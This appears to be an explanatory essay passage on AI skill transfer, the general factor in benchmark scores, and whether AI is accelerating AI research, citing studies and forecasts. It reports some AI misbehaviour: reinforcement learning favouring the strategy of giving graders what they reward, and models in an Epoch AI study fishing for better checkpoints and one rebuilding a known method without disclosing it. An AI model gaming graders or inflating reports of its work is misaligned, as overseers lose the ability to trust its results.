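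To check whether mathematics training changed Qwen's strategies, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after the training, and had another AI model sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, all 16 of the original model's answers compared every pair of positions. After training, 11 of the 16 answers used a faster search through a sorted list. About an eighth of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question, although it might have appeared in a larger sample.

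Practice may give a model new abilities or just make it use old ones more reliably. One way to find out is to allow 1,024 attempts at each problem and count the problems solved at least once. On AIME 2024, training on mathematics made Qwen more reliable without extending the range of problems it could solve. The original model solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained version solved 25, even though the trained version was more than twice as likely to succeed on a single attempt.

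On BoxNet, a reasoning task at which the original model rarely succeeded, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% after training on mathematics, and to 67% after training on mathematics and programming. Neither version was trained on BoxNet. A strategy that the original model almost never used may have become common enough to appear within 1,024 attempts. For most purposes this is as good as a new ability, because a strategy that appears only after thousands of failures is of no practical use.

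These models are all small by 2026 standards, and the practice was brief. A much larger model might represent different fields in a more unified way and transfer more of what it learns between them, but these experiments can't show that it does.

### One factor behind many tests

Researchers can also compare existing models to see whether those that do well on one task do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, *g* or general intelligence, explains this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests.

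The figures for AI are higher. Krakauer analysed 19 language models with scores on the same five tests, and a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered 156 models and ten tests, and its main factor accounted for 75%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found average correlations between tests of 0.56 and 0.73.

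This looks like strong evidence that AI ability is general, but the same pattern could arise without any transfer. Suppose that a developer trains five skills separately and gives each of them more compute every year. Old models will be bad at all five and new models good at all five. If old models average 40 points on every test and new ones 80, with a random scatter of 5 points around each average, the correlation between any two tests is

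20² / (20² + 5²) = 400/425 ≈ 0.94

With five tests, one factor would account for about 95% of the variation, more than Krakauer found. Yet among models of the same age, a high score on one test would not help predict scores on the others.

Shoe size, vocabulary and running speed also rise together in children between four and twelve, because all three increase with age. Psychologists compare people of the same age to avoid mistaking this effect for a link between abilities. Krakauer points out that AI models don't resemble a same-age sample, because developers design each one to improve on earlier ones. Models also learn from overlapping text, and developers tune them to the same well-known tests.

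Comparing models released at about the same time removes some of this effect. On four tests, Krakauer found that the main factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among seven from the middle of 2024, and 64% among four released after that. He suggests that ability became more specialised when developers began to train models for long reasoning. But four models are too few to establish this, because with so few the main factor must account for at least a third of the variation even if the tests are unrelated.

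Even a real common factor would not show that training in one skill improves others. Human test scores have one, yet narrow practice doesn't make people better at unrelated tests. The factor shows that whatever makes some people better than others, such as a healthier brain or better schooling, affects many skills at once. For AI, a larger network and more varied text could do the same, while more practice on competitive programming affects only a few skills.

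### What varied practice rewards

If a model learns narrow tricks because its practice is narrow, developers could spend the same compute on more varied practice. Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a framework for analysing this, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework measures the pressures that make a trait of a model's behaviour more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied practice favours strategies that work across many training environments.

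Training in many environments can favor general strategies over tricks that work in only one. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn a reward 10,000 times, and so can a general strategy. The model will probably learn the trick if it used the trick more often to begin with. If the developer spreads the attempts over 100 environments, each with its own trick, any one trick has only 100 chances to earn a reward, while the general strategy still has 10,000. A hundredfold increase in practice on a single task might not give the general strategy this advantage.

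An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, found a similar pattern in a simplified mathematical model. The rarer a general strategy is before training, the more varied the training has to be for that strategy to become dominant. The boundary between strategies that become dominant and those that don't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so even a very rare strategy can become dominant if there are enough environments.

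Both works focus mainly on a general strategy that developers don't want, which is to work out what the grader rewards and supply it. This strategy works wherever there is a grader, so varied practice reinforces it along with careful reasoning. A model that relied on it would improve on many unfamiliar tests, and the improvement would look like transfer. It might then do much worse in a job where nobody grades the work, or where the grader misses what the client wanted. Better scores on unfamiliar tests are therefore weaker evidence of aptitude than they seem, unless finished work is graded by a demanding client's standards.

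### A test on varied paid work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to this than most tests. It gives AI agents freelance projects that people have done for pay and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for the model of that name, which came out in November 2026. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 20.8%.

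In about a year, the success rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to about 42%, a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. This is evidence against the view that AI would excel only at exams and programming contests, because freelance work is varied and clients want a finished product. The best agent still fell short of the professional on almost three projects in five.

We can't tell from the score whether the improvement came from transfer. A model that learned to plan, check its work and finish long tasks while training on software might use the same habits to edit a video. But developers can also collect or build practice tasks in video editing and every other trade that freelancers advertise, and this practice would raise the score too. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D design, animation and video, but does not explain how it became so. A model trained separately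 in each trade may be all a client needs, but its score would give no assurance that it could do a trade it hadn't been trained in.

Anthropic's other results fit a mixture of the two. Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 on every test for which Anthropic gives both scores, as we would expect if general ability had improved. But the gains were uneven. The odds of success rose by a factor of about 1.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions, 3.2 on the Remote Labor Index, and 4.9 on a test of controlling simulated robots. Direct practice with robots could explain the largest gain, but so could a general improvement that matters most for robots, such as better vision.

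A developer could tell these explanations apart by training two models with the same compute and leaving one trade, such as video editing, out of the second model's training. If the second model did nearly as well on video projects, most of its skill at them would have come from training on other tasks. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the leading models, because developers don't publish their training data.

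## Whether better AI speeds up the making of better AI

An AI developer can use a finished model to help build the next one. If the next model is better at this work, it can help build the one after it, and the gains may compound.

### Twenty years or a few months

Human gains hardly compound because nobody can redesign a brain. A scholar who discovered what makes some brains work better could at most apply this to the next generation, which would need at least 20 years to grow up and start doing research. Those children would also have to learn to talk, read and count from the beginning, whatever their parents knew.

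Developers can train a new model in months and copy it in minutes. If one copy learns something through a change in its parameters, they can load the new parameters into every other copy. A new model often starts from random numbers, so in a sense it starts over, as each person does. But its developer keeps the code, the training data and the records of failed experiments, and can use the old model to write practice tasks for the new one.

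Short cycles matter even when each gain is small. If every generation is 1% more capable than the last, a new generation every six months raises ability by 49% over 20 years, because there are 40 generations in that time, compared with 1% if a new generation comes only every 20 years.

Some parts of AI research stay slow no matter who does them. A training method that works on small models may fail on large ones, and the only sure way to find out is to train a large one. The forum post *You can't skip exploration* argues that even the best reasoner in the world, with as much general knowledge as everyone else combined, would have to run experiments to make new discoveries. Experiments need chips, which the developer also needs for training and for serving customers.

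AI systems are also opaque, which weakens Hobson's point that a machine can rewrite its own source code. The code that runs a modern model is short, and nearly all of the model's ability lies in parameters that nobody knows how to improve by hand. A model doing AI research therefore works much as human researchers do, by changing the training method, training another model and checking whether the new model is better.

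### When automated research accelerates

Whether research done by AI speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much an AI system can do with a given amount of compute. They ask whether r is above or below one.

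In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. But the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each further doubling, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the rest follow like this:

| Software efficiency | Years taken if r = 2 | If r = 1 | If r = 0.5 |
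|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 times | 1.7 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 times | 2.2 | 3 | 7 |
| 32 times | 2.8 | 5 | 31 |
| 1,024 times | 3.3 | 10 | 1,023 |

With r = 2, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last. The formula reaches infinity after about 3.4 years, so something would have to interrupt the growth before then. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, but efficiency still rises by the same amount every year, with no ceiling.

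Nobody has a good measurement of r for leading AI systems. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better methods bring a threefold gain each year, which is 1.6 doublings. If research effort has been doubling every year, r is about 1.6 and progress from automated research would accelerate. If effort has been quadrupling, r is about 0.8 and progress would slow. Both growth rates are plausible, because effort includes staff and the compute they use for experiments, and these have probably grown at different rates. With the higher estimate of sixfold progress a year, r would be 2.6 or 1.3. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, say that the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve them.

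The need for experiments also raises the threshold for acceleration. If research depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, doubling the labour alone raises research output by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4. Efficiency would then have to double more than twice for each doubling of effort before research accelerated, and at r = 2 research would neither speed up nor slow down. The threshold might not rise that far, because more efficient software can also reduce the compute some experiments need. Eth and Davidson discuss the need for growing compute and the time it takes to train new systems as possible obstacles.

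### Yudkowsky on reinvested thinking

Four years before he answered Chollet, Yudkowsky (2013) asked a more general version of this question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He wanted to know how much extra thinking a mind gains when it uses its thinking to make a larger, faster or better-designed mind. He began with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split more atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1.

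Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. Without those neutrons, k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the length of each cycle can matter as much as the growth it produces, as it does with 20-year human generations. Fermi could predict what would happen because he understood uranium, but Yudkowsky admitted that we have no comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a mind.

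He described one possible world for each range of k. In the first, k is below 1 because results grow only with the logarithm of the work. A system that invests a million units of work gets back 6, the base-10 logarithm of a million. If it adds those 6 units to the million and invests the total, it gets back 6.000003. In such a world, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy would.

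The outcome in this example depends heavily on what the system can do with its gains. If a system with a result of 6 could make compute ten times cheaper, the same budget would buy ten million units of work and the next result would be 7. If it could cut the price tenfold again after each gain, the result would rise by 1 each time and never level off. Logarithmic returns therefore rule out compounding only if the improvements don't multiply the resources available for the next attempt.

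In Yudkowsky's second world, k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while clever people reinvested their discoveries, and no single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of the total. He attributed this view to Hanson, who had predicted that an economy with AI workers would double in a month to a year.

He defended the third, in which k is well above 1. People invented agriculture, science and computers, and each invention helped to produce the next, but nobody could use them to enlarge or speed up a human brain. An AI could make such improvements to itself, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than ours. He added that, unlike uranium, an intelligent agent looks for ways around obstacles.

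This argument's strength is that it explains why human history might understate what AI can do. But people did reinvest in thinking in a different way, since farming and industry fed a larger population, which included more inventors. We can therefore learn from history what happened when the number of minds grew and their design stayed the same. We can't learn how much a better design would have added, which Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on.

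### Thorstad: ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified such strong conclusions. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and questions only how fast it would grow from there. Exponential growth is often too slow to produce such an explosion. An intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's much faster model, intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

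Thorstad argues that claims like this need very strong evidence, and that early acceleration is not enough. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

He also compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet crop yields grew 15% more slowly. Chip capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research effort by the end of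 the period as at the start.

The chip figures support Thorstad less than they seem to. Doubling every two years for 43 years is about 21 doublings of capacity, while an eighteenfold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity, an r of about 5. So r can be well above 1 even when ideas are getting much harder to find. Doubling the capacity of chips did not double the number of engineers designing them, so the chip industry's progress did not keep accelerating. With automated research, better software would in effect supply more researchers.

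Still, an r of 5 for chips doesn't establish an r above 1 for AI software, let alone for intelligence. Thorstad mentions claims that the intelligence of machines has grown 33 million times in 50 years, and asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for that to be true. Twenty-five doublings of hardware would give about the same figure. If each doubling of software efficiency makes an AI only slightly better at research, the feedback loop can weaken even where efficiency is easy to improve.

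His point about population also applies to r, which need not stay constant. If r were 2 for the first five doublings and then dropped to 0.5, software would become 32 times as efficient in less than three years, and progress would then slow. The explosion would stop, as Thorstad expects, but the AI it produced could still be far more capable than any person.

### From good judgement to a forecast

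The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to estimate how much better at research an AI becomes as its effective compute grows. Its model, published as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), gives most weight to what the group calls research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The forum post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* explains that taste is so valuable because a researcher who picks the right experiment needs less compute to learn the same thing.

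The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand a taste of 3.7, meaning 3.7 times as much progress from the same experiments. The best in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by

3.7^(1/3.1) ≈ 1.53

The model then assumes that an AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations each time its effective compute doubles. This assumption allows the spread among people to be used to forecast AI progress. For example, if each doubling added a hypothetical 0.6 of a standard deviation, the AI's taste would grow by a factor of 1.53^0.6, or about 1.29, per doubling.

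Suppose that the number of chips is fixed and that each doubling of software efficiency takes 20% more research effort than the last. Taste has improved by 29%, so the next doubling takes 1.2/1.29 as long, or 7% less time. The project calls this a taste-only singularity, because better judgement alone makes each doubling quicker. If each doubling instead took 40% more effort than the last, the next would take 9% longer. Progress would then keep slowing, and the developer would need more chips to reach superintelligence. With the settings favoured by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 38% chance of a taste-only singularity.

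Extrapolating from people to machines is doubtful beyond the human range. Redwood Research calculates that in a field of two million people, someone seven standard deviations above the median would be the best researcher in about 400,000 Earths. Under the model's rule, an AI nine standard deviations up would have about 45 times the median researcher's taste, before applying the model's eventual limit on taste, but nobody has observed a mind like that. If each standard deviation beyond the best people multiplied taste by only 1.2, a doubling of effective compute would improve taste by 12%. With ideas getting 20% harder to find, each doubling would then take 8% longer than the last, so the loop that accelerated within the human range would slow down above it.

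The human figures may mislead for other reasons. Successful researchers attract better colleagues and more resources, so some of the gap attributed to judgement may be due to luck. The forecasters' evidence that a standard deviation is worth as much at the top of the range as in the middle is a survey with 12 responses. Judgement also depends on experience of particular experiments, and some of it goes out of date as a field changes. An AI that learned its judgement from old papers might have to run many experiments of its own to keep it up to date.

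### What happened when AI tried research

AI systems can already do part of the work of building other AI systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports OpenAI's account of how its model Sol, given a brief prompt, found training settings, chose the chips and ran the final stage of Luna's training. Sol helped to build another AI by carrying out a training run, not by inventing a new training method.

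In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which describes a test of whether AI could invent a training method. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen it to develop a method that would beat a strong older one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

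GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. On a generous reading it achieved 35%, but its method slowed training, and it seems to have copied existing techniques. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement.

Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. When the models could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Repeating runs raises the best score by chance alone. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. If people have to check every result an AI reports, they save much less time by using it.

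The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in their training data, so the task no longer tested whether they could invent the method themselves. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, which suggests they had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

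Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents a less structured task. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's data have changed. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra chip time and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejecting both.

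The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas much like the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on tiny datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

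The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though Kirgis and colleagues say the quality was plainly poor. Two papers and one training method are also a small sample, and developers have since released stronger models. The studies are still useful because they agree about where the difficulty lies. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents beat human experts on tasks with a single score to improve, such as training a small model faster.

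The work that people still do limits how much automation can speed up research. Suppose a project takes 80 days of engineering and 20 days of judgement. If AI did the engineering instantly but people still did the rest, the project would take 20 days, so faster engineering alone can't make it more than five times as fast. Only an AI with better judgement could remove that limit.

### The measured speed-up

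Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying what happens when people and AI work on AI research together. They interviewed employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI speeds up the making of AI, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

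METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

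If the pace of overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), a colleague of the METR team who did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute, so if compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Discovering methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also makes new ideas harder to find sooner, so Cotra guesses that researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times.

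A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with the failed research projects. If people still had to supply all the judgement, that judgement could take no more than a tenth of the time the work used to take. It may take that little, or AI may also help with judgement when a person is there to correct it. The models inside Anthropic may also be better than the ones in the tests. Or the speed-up may be smaller than Cotra thinks, which would be consistent with the lower end of METR's range.

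The doubled pace shows that better AI is speeding up the making of AI, but it doesn't yet show that r is above 1. AI could double the pace of research once, by taking over the tasks it does well, without raising it further. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes some of the improvements that agents have found in small experiments, such as adjusted settings and even a change in the random starting numbers. If most of the recent gains are this easy to find, the pace will fall back when they run out. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; "RSI" is recursive self-improvement) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. A pace that kept rising from two to three and then four times the old rate, without a matching increase in compute, would be much better evidence of compounding.

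Forecasters did not expect the speed-up. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect an AI that could replace all human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

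That is a large change to make mainly because of one report whose best evidence is secret. The forecasters had reason to revise a model that did so badly, but its failure is also a reason to distrust the revised version's predictions. Better measurements may be hard to get. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the skills AI research requires are becoming harder to measure.

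### Can a crowd of AI agents improve itself?

Chiang thought that self-improvement happens in civilisation as a whole. If so, Caplan was wrong to look for it in individuals. A society that writes down its discoveries can do more every century, as the rising standard of chess suggests, even if no individual gets cleverer.

This is a good objection to the idea of a lone program that rewrites itself, but a much weaker one to AI progress in general, because AI doesn't have to work alone. A developer can run thousands of agents that specialise, criticise each other's work and keep a shared record of their findings, as OpenAI did with its 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. If civilisation improves itself by combining many ordinary minds, a large enough group of AI agents might do the same, even if no agent is cleverer than a good human researcher. The agents could also use their discoveries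 to train better agents, which human societies have never been able to do with people.

But more agents do not bring proportionally more progress. In the AI Futures model, the value of programmers working in parallel grows roughly as the square root of their number, so a million are worth about 1,000 times as much as one. The agents also have to share chips. If a company with 1,000 researchers added 999,000 AI researchers and no hardware, each would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments as before. Most would spend their time waiting or thinking, and the company would gain mainly by choosing its experiments more carefully.

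Copies of one model are also less varied than a crowd of people. If 100 researchers each have an independent 1% chance of finding an idea, the chance that at least one finds it is 63%. If they all think the same way, that chance remains 1%. Copies of a model fall somewhere in between, because their outputs are partly random and developers can give each copy different instructions. But they share their training and probably many blind spots. People have some protection against shared blind spots because they grow up in different places and disagree.

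Civilisation also improves because discoveries spread, and AI companies try to keep some of theirs secret. Anthropic told METR that it had removed material from the report to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If each company keeps its agents' best ideas to itself, several groups will use scarce compute to make the same discoveries. But a single company with a million agents and a complete record of their work might be enough like a civilisation to keep improving on its own, if it kept finding new experiments worth running.
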